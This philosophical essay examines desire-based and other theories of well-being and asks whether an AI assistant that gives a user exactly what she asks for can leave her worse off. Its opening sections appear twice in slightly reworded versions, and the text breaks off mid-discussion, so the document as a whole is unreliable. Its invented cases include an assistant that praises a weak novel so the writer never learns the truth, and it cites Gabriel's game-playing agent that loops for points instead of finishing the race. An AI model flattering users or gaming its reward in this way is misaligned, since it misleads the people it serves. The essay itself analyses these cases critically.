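# Theories of well-being and whether getting what one wants can leave one worse off

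## What it means to be harmed by getting what one asked for

Theories of well-being are philosophical accounts of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the debate back to Plato's *Protagoras*, where the proposed answer is pleasure. A rival answer gained ground from the later nineteenth century on, partly because economists found it easier to work with. It holds that a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants. An obvious difficulty is that people sometimes seem to be worse off for getting what they want. This difficulty now has practical importance, because an AI assistant carrying out a request might do exactly what someone wants and still leave her worse off. Whether this can happen, and in which cases, depends on what "worse off" means.

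### Well-being and the other things worth caring about

Philosophers use "well-being" (or "welfare") for everything that is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. In everyday speech the word mostly refers to health, which may be part of well-being in this sense but is hardly all of it. Being good for someone is also different from being good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity is morally good and may benefit the recipients, but that doesn't settle whether it benefits the giver.

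Some philosophers have doubted that "good for" makes sense. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that if I call pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that I have it, so "for me" adds nothing. The usual reply is that Moore assumes what he wants to prove, that plain "good" can express every evaluation. T. M. Scanlon objected in 1998 that no theory is likely to explain what unites things as different as success in one's aims and close personal relations, or how to compare them. Still, someone who has to choose between a well-paid job and living near her friends does compare how her own life would go with each.

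A life can also go well or badly in ways other than well-being. A nurse who stays in a besieged city and dies there at thirty may have had an admirable life, but it was also short and frightening. Someone with inherited money may have a very good time and achieve nothing. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, distinguishes welfare from virtue, dignity, achievement and excellence, and points out that most writers on the subject do something similar. People can easily say "she is worse off" when they really think she has been foolish or has made herself a little ridiculous. They may be reacting to a loss of well-being or only to a loss of dignity, and one cannot tell which from how strongly they react.

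The distinction does not settle what well-being consists in. Aristotle held that virtue is good for the virtuous person, and someone could hold the same about achievement. But both claims need an argument, because neither follows from the fact that virtue and achievement are good.

The usual classification has three families of theory: hedonist theories, desire theories and objective lists. It is useful to split the desire theories in two and to add a mixed view, which gives five:

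- According to actual-desire theory, well-being is the satisfaction of the desires a person in fact has.
- According to informed-desire theory, it is the satisfaction of the desires she would have if she were fully informed and reasoning well.
- According to hedonism, it is the balance of pleasure over pain.
- According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she desires or enjoys them.
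- According to hybrid theory, something benefits a person only if it is objectively good and she also desires or enjoys it.

### Harm as a comparison between two lives

The most widely held account of harm is comparative. On this account, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance had it not occurred. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, 2018) sets out the account in this standard wording in order to criticise it. If you save my life but break my leg in the process, you do me some harm but benefit me overall. One attraction of the account is that it explains how death can harm someone who feels nothing afterwards, since she would otherwise have had more years of good life.

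Whether something harms a person depends on how well off she would have been without it, not on how well off she was before. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of the symptoms chronic. He ends up exactly as well off as he was the day before, but she has plainly harmed him, because without the drug he would have got better.

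The comparative account has well-known problems. Suppose you punch me in the nose, and if you hadn't, somebody would have hit me with a baseball bat. On this account, your punch benefits me, which many people find absurd. The same problem arises if an assistant orders someone a dangerous pill and she would otherwise have bought a worse one in a shop.

Carlson has a case that I think goes deeper than the punch, though it looks like a mere puzzle.

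## What it means to be harmed by getting what one asked for

Theories of well-being are accounts of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the debate back to Plato's *Protagoras*, where the proposed answer is pleasure. A rival view, that a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants, gained ground from the later nineteenth century on, largely because economists found pleasure hard to measure. An obvious difficulty for this view is that people sometimes seem to be worse off for getting what they want. The difficulty is now practical too, because an AI assistant carrying out a request might do exactly what someone wants and still leave her worse off. Whether this can really happen, and in which cases, depends on what "worse off" means.

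### Well-being and the other things worth caring about

Philosophers use "well-being" (and "welfare", which means the same here) for whatever is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. This may include health, which is what the word mostly refers to in everyday speech, but is hardly limited to it. Something can be good without being good for a particular person or thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. A gift to charity is morally good and may benefit the recipients, but it doesn't necessarily benefit the giver.

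Some philosophers have doubted that "good for" makes sense. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that someone who calls pleasure good for her can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that her having it is good, so "for her" adds nothing. One reply is that Moore assumes what he wants to prove, that plain "good" can express every evaluation. T. M. Scanlon objected in 1998 that no theory is likely to explain what unites things as different as success in one's aims and personal relations, or how to compare them. Still, someone choosing between a well-paid job and living near her friends does compare them, by considering how her own life would go with each.

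A life can also be good or bad by standards other than well-being. A nurse who stays in a besieged city and dies there at thirty may have had an admirable life, but it was also short and frightening. Someone with inherited money may have a very good time and achieve nothing. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, distinguishes welfare from virtue, dignity, achievement and excellence, and points out that many writers on the subject do the same. We can easily say "she is worse off" when we really think she has been foolish or has made herself a little ridiculous. We may be responding to a loss of well-being or only to a loss of dignity, and the strength of our reaction doesn't show which.

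The distinction does not settle what well-being consists in. Aristotle held that virtue is good for the virtuous person, and someone could hold the same about achievement. But either claim needs an argument, because it doesn't follow from virtue and achievement being good.

The usual classification has three families of theory: hedonist theories, desire theories and objective lists. Splitting the desire theories in two and adding a mixed view gives five:

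- According to actual-desire theory, well-being is the satisfaction of the desires a person in fact has.
- According to informed-desire theory, it is the satisfaction of the desires she would have if she were fully informed and reasoning well.
- According to hedonism, it is the balance of pleasure over pain.
- According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she desires or enjoys them.
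- According to hybrid theory, something benefits a person only if it is objectively good and she also desires or enjoys it.

### Harm as a comparison between two lives

The most widely held account of harm is comparative. In its standard wording, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been on balance better off had it not occurred. Carlson (2018) sets out this wording in order to criticise the account in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*. A rescuer who breaks someone's leg while saving her life does her some harm, but benefits her overall. The account is attractive partly because it explains how death can harm someone who feels nothing afterwards. She is harmed because she would otherwise have had more years of good life.

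Whether something harms a person depends on how things would have gone without it, not on how they were before. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of the symptoms chronic. He ends up as well off as he was before the drug, but she has plainly harmed him, because without it he would have recovered fully.

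The account has well-known problems. Suppose one man punches another and breaks his nose, but somebody else would otherwise have hit the victim with a baseball bat. The account implies that the punch benefits the victim, which many people find plainly false. The same problem arises if an assistant orders someone a dangerous pill and she would otherwise have bought a worse one in a shop.

Carlson adds a case in which a machine picks one of two coins and tosses it. With the winning coin, the player gains $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. With the losing coin, she loses $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If the winning coin lands tails, the formula implies that her $1,000 gain harms her, because the coin would otherwise have landed heads and she would have gained $2,000. By the same reasoning, a $1,000 loss on the losing coin benefits her, because she would otherwise have lost $2,000. Yet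 she has no reason to prefer the loss to the gain. Carlson concludes that the account cannot explain why harm is something to avoid. At the least, one learns very little from hearing that something is a harm until one knows what it is being compared with.

One remedy is to specify the alternative with which an event is compared. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) sets out a contrastive version, in which an event harms a person, relative to a stated alternative, if it causes her to be worse off than the alternative would have. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) likewise measures harm against a chosen default action. For an assistant, the default might be to refuse the request or to carry it out with a warning, and the same act can be harmful relative to one default but not the other. Carlson doubts that adding contrasts makes the comparative account work as a general theory of harm. Johansson and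 Risberg would replace that account with the simpler idea that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely.

A newer objection is more awkward because it concerns ordinary cases. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a paper in which Adam Wingårdh argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he would not have been. For example, there may be no fact about whether a man who spent the evening talking to a chatbot would otherwise have called a friend or watched television. One can stipulate the answer in an invented case but often not with real people, and a claim that an assistant has harmed someone is then shaky.

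However, we don't need a full theory of harm to decide whether getting what one wants can leave one worse off. We only need to compare a life in which the person gets the thing with one in which she doesn't, and judge which is better for her. Who or what is to blame for the difference is a separate question, and so is what would have happened if the assistant had refused and she had gone to a shop.

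Heathwood distinguishes two kinds of badness by comparing lives in different ways. Something is intrinsically bad for a person if, given two lives exactly alike except that only one contains it, the life that contains it is worse for her. Something is all-things-considered bad for a person if the life she would lead with it is worse for her than the life she would lead without it. Only the all-things-considered comparison includes causes and effects, and it is in effect the comparative account of harm.

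Heathwood gives the example of a thirsty man who drinks from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Quenching his thirst is not intrinsically bad for him, but it is bad for him all things considered, because he then falls ill. Something can also be intrinsically bad for a person but good for her all things considered. The pain of a dentist's drill is intrinsically bad for the patient, at least if hedonism is true, but having it may still be much better for her than years of toothache.

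Almost all theories allow that satisfying a desire can lead to something bad, and Heathwood uses this fact to defend even the simplest desire theory. The theories disagree about whether satisfying a desire can be worthless or bad in itself.

### Four things "what she wants" can mean

Suppose a woman tells her assistant to book the first train to Leeds tomorrow. "What she wants" could mean what she literally asked for, a seat on the earliest train. It could also mean her purpose in asking, which is to get to Leeds early. She wants to get there early only because her brother has an operation at noon and she wants to see him beforehand. Philosophers call her desire to see him a basic desire, because she wants this for its own sake. If she also wants to have breakfast with her children, her basic desires may conflict, and "what she wants" could then mean what she most wants on balance.

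Now suppose the first train is slow and arrives at one o'clock, while a later express would have got her there at ten. The assistant books the first train. She gets exactly what she asked for and is worse off as a result. This doesn't show whether satisfied desires can harm people, because she wanted to see her brother and the train she asked for kept her from doing so.

In many apparent cases of harm by wish-fulfilment, people get what they asked for but not what they wanted. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Gabriel's modern example is an artificial agent trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He therefore distinguishes an AI that follows a person's instructions from one that does what the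 person intends, and both of these from one that does what is in the person's interest.

Desires for means are especially prone to this kind of failure because they rest on beliefs about what the means will achieve. In Heathwood's example, someone wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies and thinks this will let him. If the disc is scratched, he has satisfied his desire to turn on the player but gained nothing. According to Heathwood, all parties to the debate agree that a desire theory should count only basic desires for this reason.

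Satisfying a basic desire still does not guarantee that a person is better off. The man at the river may want to quench his thirst for its own sake, and he does quench it. But he presumably wants even more not to be sick, so on balance he has not got what he most wanted. In the hardest cases, the words of a person's request, the means, her basic desire and the balance of her desires all point to the same thing, she gets it, and her life still seems to go worse.

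### An assistant that harms by succeeding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He has since called this property intent alignment, and in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP he described it as "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". The person the AI acts for is called its principal.

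The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, and not how much it knows or how good it is at its job. In an example of Christiano's, an AI that buys apples because it thinks its principal likes them is still aligned if she in fact prefers oranges. An intent-aligned AI can therefore harm its principal through ignorance or incompetence, and nobody disputes this. The more interesting claim is that it can harm her by succeeding. For that, three things have to be true at once:

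1. The AI tried to do what its principal wanted.
2. It succeeded.
3. The principal is worse off than she would have been without that success.

The argument works only if "what she wanted" means the same thing in both of its first two premises. The assistant that books the slow train tries to give the woman what she wants in the sense that it does its best for her, and it succeeds in the sense that it books the train she named. But it does not get her to her brother in time, so if "what she wanted" is the visit, the second premise is false and the case is an ordinary failure.

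Someone who knew what the AI was trying to do, what the principal wanted and what happened could judge whether the first two premises are true. She might still be unable to judge the third, that the principal is worse off, because the comparative account of harm requires comparing two lives to see which is better for the principal but leaves open what makes one life better than another. Hanna (2015), who defends the comparative account, accepts this in *Harm* and suggests that a theory of harm may have to be combined with a theory of well-being to answer some of our questions.

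Whether the three premises are compatible can depend on the theory of well-being. If being well off just is getting what one most wants on balance, then an assistant that gives someone exactly that seems unable to harm them. If friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, then getting what they most want can leave them worse off when it means losing friends. Gabriel remarks that what is good for us can differ systematically from the preferences we reveal in our choices. This is hard to deny, since choices often rest on mistakes, but it doesn't show that what is good for us can differ from what we want for its own sake.

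### Three test requests

The following cases are invented. Each includes a stipulation about what would otherwise have happened, so that there are two definite lives to compare.

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to order a supplement that she has read will give her more energy. She wrongly believes it is safe, and the assistant orders it without checking. The supplement does give her more energy, which she wants for its own sake, but after some months it damages her liver. Without it she would have been somewhat tired but perfectly healthy. She wants to be healthy much more than she wants to be energetic, so by giving her what she asked for, the assistant has satisfied one basic desire but frustrated a stronger one.

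A man talks to an AI companion every evening. He enjoys it and prefers it to anything else he could do. Over a few years his friends drift away, and he does not miss them. Without the companion he would have kept seeing them, and would have enjoyed those evenings about as much as he now enjoys his evenings with the companion. Unlike the woman with the supplement, he has no false belief about what he is getting and never regrets it. If he is worse off, it can't be because he is unhappy or because he wanted something else more.

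A writer gives her assistant the manuscript of a novel and asks only for praise. The novel is weak, but the assistant praises it. She is delighted and never learns that it is weak. If the assistant had given its honest opinion, she would have known what was wrong with the book, but she would have been much less pleased.

One might object that the assistant has only failed to benefit the writer, which is not the same as harming her. Ben Bradley describes a similar case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Bradley finds it implausible that Batman has harmed Robin by merely failing to benefit him. Hanna replies that if Batman would otherwise have handed over the clubs, he does harm Robin by changing his mind, though only a little. The dispute matters less in the writer's case, because the question there is which of the two lives is better for her,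 whether or not the difference counts as harm. To answer it, a desire theorist would want to know whether she wants the novel to be good or only wants to hear that it is, which her request doesn't make clear.

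## Theories that count a person's actual desires

On the simplest desire theory, getting what she wants is good for a person, whatever she wants and however foolish the desire. A novelist who wants praise benefits from hearing it, and one who wants to write a good book benefits from writing one. The theory appeals mostly because of the idea that what is good for someone must engage her in some way. As Heathwood remarks in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, it is hard to believe that anyone could benefit a woman by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will.

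Many philosophers reject the theory because people can want things that are bad for them. James Griffin called this objection "overwhelming". Heathwood argues in his 2005 paper on defective desires that even the crudest version of the theory withstands this objection.

### How the sum works

The crudest version consists of three theses:

1. Every satisfied basic desire is intrinsically good for the person who has it, and every frustrated one is intrinsically bad for her.
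2. A satisfied desire is as good for her as the desire is intense, and a frustrated desire is as bad for her as the desire is intense.
3. The value of a life for the person who lives it is the sum of these amounts.

A person's welfare is the total intensity of her satisfied basic desires minus the total intensity of her frustrated ones. The same calculation gives her welfare over a day or a year.

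Desire theories usually count only basic desires, but this may exclude some desires that matter to well-being. Heathwood imagines a father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card, and does. This seems good for the father, even if he wants the marks only for what they will lead to.

A desire is "satisfied", in the technical sense used here, when what the person wants to be true is true, whether or not she feels satisfied or even finds out. Parfit (1984) describes a problem case in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He meets a stranger who seems to be dying, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. The crude theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Heathwood agrees, and thinks the theory is probably false for this reason. He claims only that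 defective desires don't refute it.

### The argument from defective desires

Heathwood reduces the many versions of the objection to one argument:

1. There are defective desires, that is, desires whose satisfaction does not make their subject better off.
2. If the actual-desire theory is true, there are no defective desires.
3. So the actual-desire theory is not true.

The argument is valid only if "defective" means the same thing throughout. The word could mean that satisfying the desire is bad for the person all things considered, or bad for her in itself. Heathwood replies that neither reading makes both premises true.

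Suppose the man who drinks from the polluted river has a thirst of intensity 5, and the resulting illness frustrates desires with a total intensity of 12, such as his desires to be free of nausea and to go hiking. If he drinks, his total is 5 − 12 = −7. If he goes thirsty, it is −5. Drinking leaves him worse off, even though it satisfies a basic desire. On the all-things-considered reading, the theory itself therefore implies that his thirst is defective, so premise 2 is false.

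These figures are simplified, because the man who stays well presumably also gets to hike and feel fine. Satisfying those desires adds 12, so going thirsty comes to 12 − 5 = 7, and the gap between the two lives grows from 2 to 14. On this count, drinking leaves him worse off whenever the desires that the illness frustrates are together stronger than his thirst, which is roughly what one would expect.

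To test the other reading, Heathwood imagines both lives ending a few minutes after the man drinks or decides not to, before any illness sets in. The life in which he quenches his thirst seems plainly better for him than the one in which he dies thirsty. Quenching his thirst was therefore good in itself, so if "defective" means intrinsically defective, his thirst does not support premise 1.

Heathwood handles irrational desires in the same way. A man knows he needs the dentist but can't face the drill, so he stays at home, and years of toothache frustrate many more desires than the drill would have. If he were going to die straight after the appointment, it seems he would do better to skip it and spend his last minutes on something he liked. This suggests that nothing is wrong with the desire to avoid drilling apart from its consequences.

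The reply depends on adding up desires over a whole life. A theory that counted only present desires would do much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an adolescent so angry with his mother for forbidding a nightclub that what he most wants at that moment is to shoot himself in retaliation. He would obviously be better off putting the gun down. A theory that sums over his whole life can explain this, since he would lose decades of satisfied desires, though most of these are desires he doesn't have yet.

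So even on the crudest actual-desire theory, getting what one wants can leave one worse off, but only if satisfying that desire frustrates other desires or prevents other satisfactions.

### Desires that fade

Someone who watches infomercials late at night may come to badly want a device that cuts hair with a vacuum cleaner. Heathwood thinks that in most such cases the viewer gains nothing by getting the device because he no longer wants it by the time it arrives, not because an advertiser gave him the desire.

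Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, compared things that disappoint us once we get them to Dead Sea apples, which look like fruit but turn out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating". His remedy was to count only the desires of a well-informed person. Heathwood instead counts a desire as satisfied only while the person has the thing and still wants it. On this view, if a woman wants fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, when she has stopped caring about it, her desire for fame was never satisfied. A desire's contribution to her well-being depends on how long she has the thing while still wanting it and how strongly she wants it during that time, regardless of how long she waited for it. A mild desire that stays satisfied all day can therefore count for more than a strong one satisfied for a minute.

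On this account, the unwanted haircutting device is worth nothing to its owner, though it isn't bad for him unless he spent money he needed for something else. Heathwood accepts that if the owner is instead still pleased with it months later, he is better off, and calls this the anti-paternalist answer. He adds that he can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires, and that satisfying such a desire may well be bad all things considered.

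Heathwood's test works when an advertiser plants one odd wish in an otherwise ordinary mind, but it works less well the more thorough the interference is. If a cult replaces nearly everything a recruit cares about, few of his old desires remain to conflict with the new ones, and by this test the new ones are as authentic as anyone's.

Requiring a desire and its object to occur at the same time also helps with desires that change over time, which Richard Brandt considered the fundamental difficulty for desire theories. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to skydive on his fortieth birthday, then losing all interest and becoming terrified as the day approaches. It seems best for him not to jump, however long he had wanted to. R. M. Hare's version of the theory gives this result because it counts only what a person wants at a given time for that same time.

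But if Heathwood then spends years wishing he had jumped, it might have been better for him to force himself out of the plane, for the sake of those later desires. This would mean that desires about the past count but not desires about the future. Heathwood has a possible explanation for this odd asymmetry, which is that a person can know that a present desire or a desire about the past is satisfied, whereas nobody can yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future. If awareness is what matters, however, the theory needs a further restriction, which affects what it implies about deception.

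### Bad taste, cruelty and counting grass

A critic can grant all of this and still hold that some desires are worthless to satisfy, whatever they lead to. Heathwood considers twin brothers, one who prefers Mozart and one who prefers Muzak, the recorded background music of lifts and waiting rooms. The theory can explain why the Mozart lover may have the better life. Muzak soon becomes boring, and a man with no other musical interests then has no music he wants to hear. A love of Mozart may also grow more intense, so that satisfying it counts for more. Both explanations depend on the circumstances, and someone who will never afford concerts and fine dinners may be better off keeping cheap tastes.

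Testing whether the taste itself is a defect requires removing these differences. Suppose both twins spend an hour in a dentist's waiting room, one listening to the speakers and the other to Mozart on headphones, with equally strong desires and equal enjoyment. The theory implies that the hour is equally good for both. Most people will probably accept this, because although the Mozart lover has better taste, it would be strange to feel sorry for his brother.

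It is harder to accept that satisfying cruel or degrading desires makes a person better off. Heathwood adapts an example from G. E. Moore in which people's strongest desires are for perpetual sex with animals, and borrows another from Fred Feldman in which a terrorist wants above all to see children suffer and gets his wish. The theory implies that these people are well off, provided their desires don't bring much frustration with them. It doesn't imply that their world is a good one or that anybody should help to bring it about. Heathwood even thinks the terrorist's welfare explains part of our outrage, since it is maddening that such a horrible man is doing so well. This point is fair but doesn't prove much, because one can be just as outraged that the terrorist enjoys himself and gets away with it while leaving open whether his enjoyment is good for him.

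John Rawls describes a man who harms nobody and wants only to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could make important progress in applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. The objection is that such a life is pointless, and Heathwood considers what that could mean. Counting grass doesn't fail as a means to something else, because the man wants to do it for its own sake. It isn't evil, and although it is morally neutral, so are stamp collecting and playing the piano, which few people would call pointless. The remaining possibility is that it lacks excellence. Heathwood agrees that it does, but he treats excellence and welfare as separate standards for judging a life. He adds that stopping the man from counting would probably harm him.

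### Whether "other scales" answer the objection

Heathwood answers all these cases in much the same way. He argues that the life in question scores badly for virtue, dignity, excellence or achievement, and that people mistake this for a low score on welfare. He imagines a defender of the theory saying that Moore's character is well off, even though his life is pathetic and one would not wish it on anyone.

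Heathwood considers the objection that a theorist could protect any account of welfare in this way, by moving whatever it leaves out onto another scale. He denies that his concept of welfare, which many other writers share, is peculiar or empty. Welfare as he understands it still gives a person reasons to act, so he accepts that the terrorist has a reason to do what he does. The theory can also still turn out to be false. The case of the dying stranger counts against it because the theory implies a benefit where there seems to be none, and appealing to another scale will not explain that away.

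Heathwood accepts that success really benefits the terrorist, but denies that this gives other people any reason to help him. This is a drawback of his view, since one might think the benefit would give them at least some reason. On his view, a benefit to someone gives that person a reason, while other people have reason to promote what is good overall, which depends partly on what people deserve. In his later survey, Heathwood acknowledges that accepting such cases may mean giving up the idea that benefiting someone is always a reason to do something.

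The remark about not wishing such a life on anyone faces a further difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Darwall suggests that something contributes to a person's welfare if and only if one ought to want it for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. Suppose the grass-counter's mother wishes he had become a mathematician. If she wishes it for the sake of mathematics, or because she would like to be proud of him, her wish has nothing to do with his welfare. But she might well wish it for his sake, and if she is right to, Darwall's suggestion implies that he is missing something that would be good for him. Heathwood could reply that people who love someone want her to be both excellent and well off, and want both for her sake.

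The distinction between welfare and excellence is real, and most theories need it, so this reply doesn't change the subject. But the distinction alone doesn't show whether the grass-counter's loss is one of welfare or of excellence. The terrorist has victims and does a great wrong, which is enough to explain our horror without supposing that he loses anything himself. The grass-counter need not harm anyone else, and it is much less clear that what people regret in his case is something other than how things go for him. The reply shows that an actual-desire theorist can consistently keep her view, but it offers little reason to accept that view if one already thinks that achievement is part of a good life for the person who achieves it.

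Some critics think that desire theories have the order of explanation backwards. People who want to write a great novel usually want to because they think it would be good. They don't think it would be good because it would satisfy a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as quite implausible on reflection that satisfying a desire is what makes things good. The criticism applies less well to plain cravings, since a man can want a cup of coffee without having any view about its merits.

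### Parfit's drug and desires about one's whole life

Parfit's best-known example raises a problem with adding up satisfied desires, whereas the earlier cases raised problems with what people wanted. He imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, she will wake up with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful to have, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. She will always have plenty of the drug. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of her day is as before.

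Most people would turn this down, and would regret the addiction if Parfit injected them anyway. But suppose an addict's morning desire has an intensity of 10 and her wish to be free of the drug only 1. If each counts once a day, she gains 9 points a day and 3,285 in a year. A theory that adds up satisfactions, which Parfit calls summative, implies that he has made her much better off.

The sum may come out differently on Heathwood's version, which takes into account how long a desire and its object coincide. Suppose an injection takes ten minutes and she spends her sixteen waking hours wishing to be free of the addiction. In units of intensity times hours, the injection then adds less than 2 and the frustrated wish subtracts 16. Parfit can restore his result by supposing that she hardly ever thinks about the addiction, or that the craving is far stronger. His example still works as an objection,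 but it requires more assumptions than it first appears to.

Ignoring desires that a person would rather not have doesn't save the summative theory. Someone in great pain has an intense desire not to be in that state, and she would rather not have that desire, because without it the state wouldn't be painful. Parfit shows that if the theory ignored the desire, it would imply that great pain isn't bad for her. Counting only the desires a person wants to have is no better. As Heathwood points out, animals and people who never think about their desires would then gain nothing from satisfying them.

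Parfit proposes counting only global desires, which are about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. On this view, a life without the drug is better for the addict because that is the life she wants. Her desire for this morning's injection does not count, since she has already taken such desires into account in deciding what kind of life she wants.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, finds the notion of a global desire hard to pin down. Even an ambition as large as becoming a philosopher isn't a desire about one's whole life. If desires about a part of one's life considered as a whole also count, the addict's morning craving for an injection might be global too. It is also unclear why a desire should override others because it is about something larger. Someone with a severe religious upbringing may want a life free of certain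 innocent pleasures that she enjoys every day. She would be best off without the aversion, but if she can't get rid of it, Heathwood thinks she is better off enjoying the pleasures and putting up with a little self-disapproval.

Heathwood also doubts that Parfit's drug case is possible as described. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it and still wants it while it happens, yet gets no pleasure from it. But on Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it at the time. If the injections are pleasant and do no damage, the drug is like morning coffee, and introducing someone to coffee does her no harm. Heathwood suggests that the word "addiction" misleads people here because it normally implies distress or serious trouble.

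The comparison with coffee is persuasive only if the injections have to be pleasant. If people can be driven to seek something that doesn't appeal to them at all, Parfit's case stands. Heathwood's other answer is to count only desires for things a person finds truly appealing, not mere dispositions to pursue them. This gives the right result about a joyless drug, but it means giving up the claim that every desire counts, at least in the broad sense of "desire" in which wanting something is just being disposed to try to get it.

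Parfit's other argument for global theories compares two possible lives. One lasts fifty years and is extremely happy and successful. The other goes on indefinitely and is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If the second life lasts long enough, its small satisfactions will add up to more than those of the first. Parfit doesn't believe the second life would be better, and he would globally prefer the first.

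In reply, Heathwood observes that if Parfit spent the long life wishing for the short one, this frustration might outweigh the small pleasures, and the sum would then favour the short life. To avoid this, we can suppose that he has no such wish. Heathwood then proposes a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95 per cent as good at any moment. Every step multiplies the total by 1.9, and almost anyone would take it, since a hundred years that are nearly as good surely beat fifty. But some ninety steps bring the quality down to about 1 per cent of what it was, and if each life is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first. Global theories don't easily avoid this conclusion, because a person who prefers the longer life at every step must either prefer the last life to the first or have circular preferences. So the example supports global theories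 less than Parfit supposed, though it may also make one wonder whether welfare adds up in this way at all.

Some philosophers argue that life-satisfaction theories, which are popular with social scientists, are global desire theories under another name. On life-satisfaction theories, a person is well off to the extent that she judges her life as a whole to be going well. To judge this, they argue, she has to compare her life with how she wants it to go overall, so being satisfied with her life is the same as having her global desires met. The two can still differ when she is misinformed. A woman who wants a faithful husband and wrongly believes she has one may be fully satisfied with a life that isn't the one she wants. The theories match only if both treat such mistakes the same way, either by requiring the judgement to be well informed or by counting a desire as met when she believes it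 is. Both theories also have trouble with animals. A dog presumably has no view of its life as a whole, so they imply that nothing is good or bad for it, which is hard to believe.

### Creating desires in order to satisfy them

Parfit's addict didn't want the drug until he gave her the desire for it, so the example also raises a question about new desires in general. If well-being is getting what one wants, does it help to acquire new desires and have them satisfied, or only to satisfy those one already has? Brian Barry drew this distinction in 1989, and philosophers now call the first answer proactive and the second reactive. The crude theory is proactive. It adds up all the satisfactions in a life, so creating a desire and then satisfying it increases the total.

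An example of Christoph Fehige's makes it look absurd that giving someone a new desire and satisfying it must benefit them. Somebody paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. This hardly seems like a favour to Kate. In an example of Heathwood's, an eccentric billionaire offers a person a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to her now, along with a pill that will gradually make her want them all and stop missing her old life. Her current life is decent but has its disappointments, and the new one would satisfy far more of her desires. Yet few people would even consider accepting the offer.

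Heathwood wouldn't take the offer either, but he believes it would make him better off. He argues that judging every possible life by the desires a person actually has leads to strange results. Someone with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine would be better off with her usual dull dinner, even if she would love the new food once she tasted it. Worse, the billionaire's offer would be bad for someone if she refuses it but good for her if she accepts. Parfit makes a similar point with a choice between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. If he would be glad of whichever he chose, a theory based only on his actual preferences would imply that each evening was better than the other. He concludes that a theory must take account of the desires a person would have in each alternative.

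The reactive view also appears to understate the harm of an early death. A carefree teenager may want very little for the years after thirty, yet dying young would deprive her of most of what makes a life good. The proactive view easily explains this, because she would have come to want many things and got them. If only her present desires count, her death harms her much less than it seems to. Much the same is true of the angry adolescent with the gun.

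A new desire also seems to count once somebody has it. If a hypnotist makes a man long for a harmonica, one may doubt that the hypnosis did him any good, but buying him a harmonica afterwards surely does. It is hard to accept this and still deny that a hypnotist who also supplies the harmonica has benefited him. Fehige's solution is that frustrated desires are bad and satisfied ones neutral, so the harmonica only removes the harm the hypnosis did. But then a life with every desire satisfied is no better for the person than never having existed, and a life with a single frustrated desire is worse. Another solution is to make welfare relative to whoever is choosing, so that a desire doesn't count relative to the person deciding whether to create it but does count relative to everyone else. Then the hypnotist and a bystander can disagree about how well the man's life goes without either of them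 being wrong, which is hard to accept.

Dale Dorsey accepts that new satisfied desires raise a person's welfare, but restricts her self-interested reasons to pursuing what she wants independently of the choice she faces. This fits the refusal to take the billionaire's pill. It also means that she can have a self-interested reason to do what leaves her worse off, which is close to a contradiction if self-interested reasons are reasons to be well off. A less strained explanation may be that people have other kinds of reasons to stay true to what they already care about. If so, the actual-desire theorist can keep the simple sum and admit that welfare isn't all that matters when one person tries to change what another wants.

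### What the theory implies for the three requests

The woman who orders the supplement is in the same position as the man at the river. Suppose her desire for energy has a strength of 4 and her desire for health a strength of 10. With the supplement her total is 4 − 10 = −6, and without it her total would have been 10 − 4 = 6. The energy is good for her in itself, but ordering the supplement was bad for her all things considered. An actual-desire theorist can conclude this without asking what she would have wanted if she had known about her liver.

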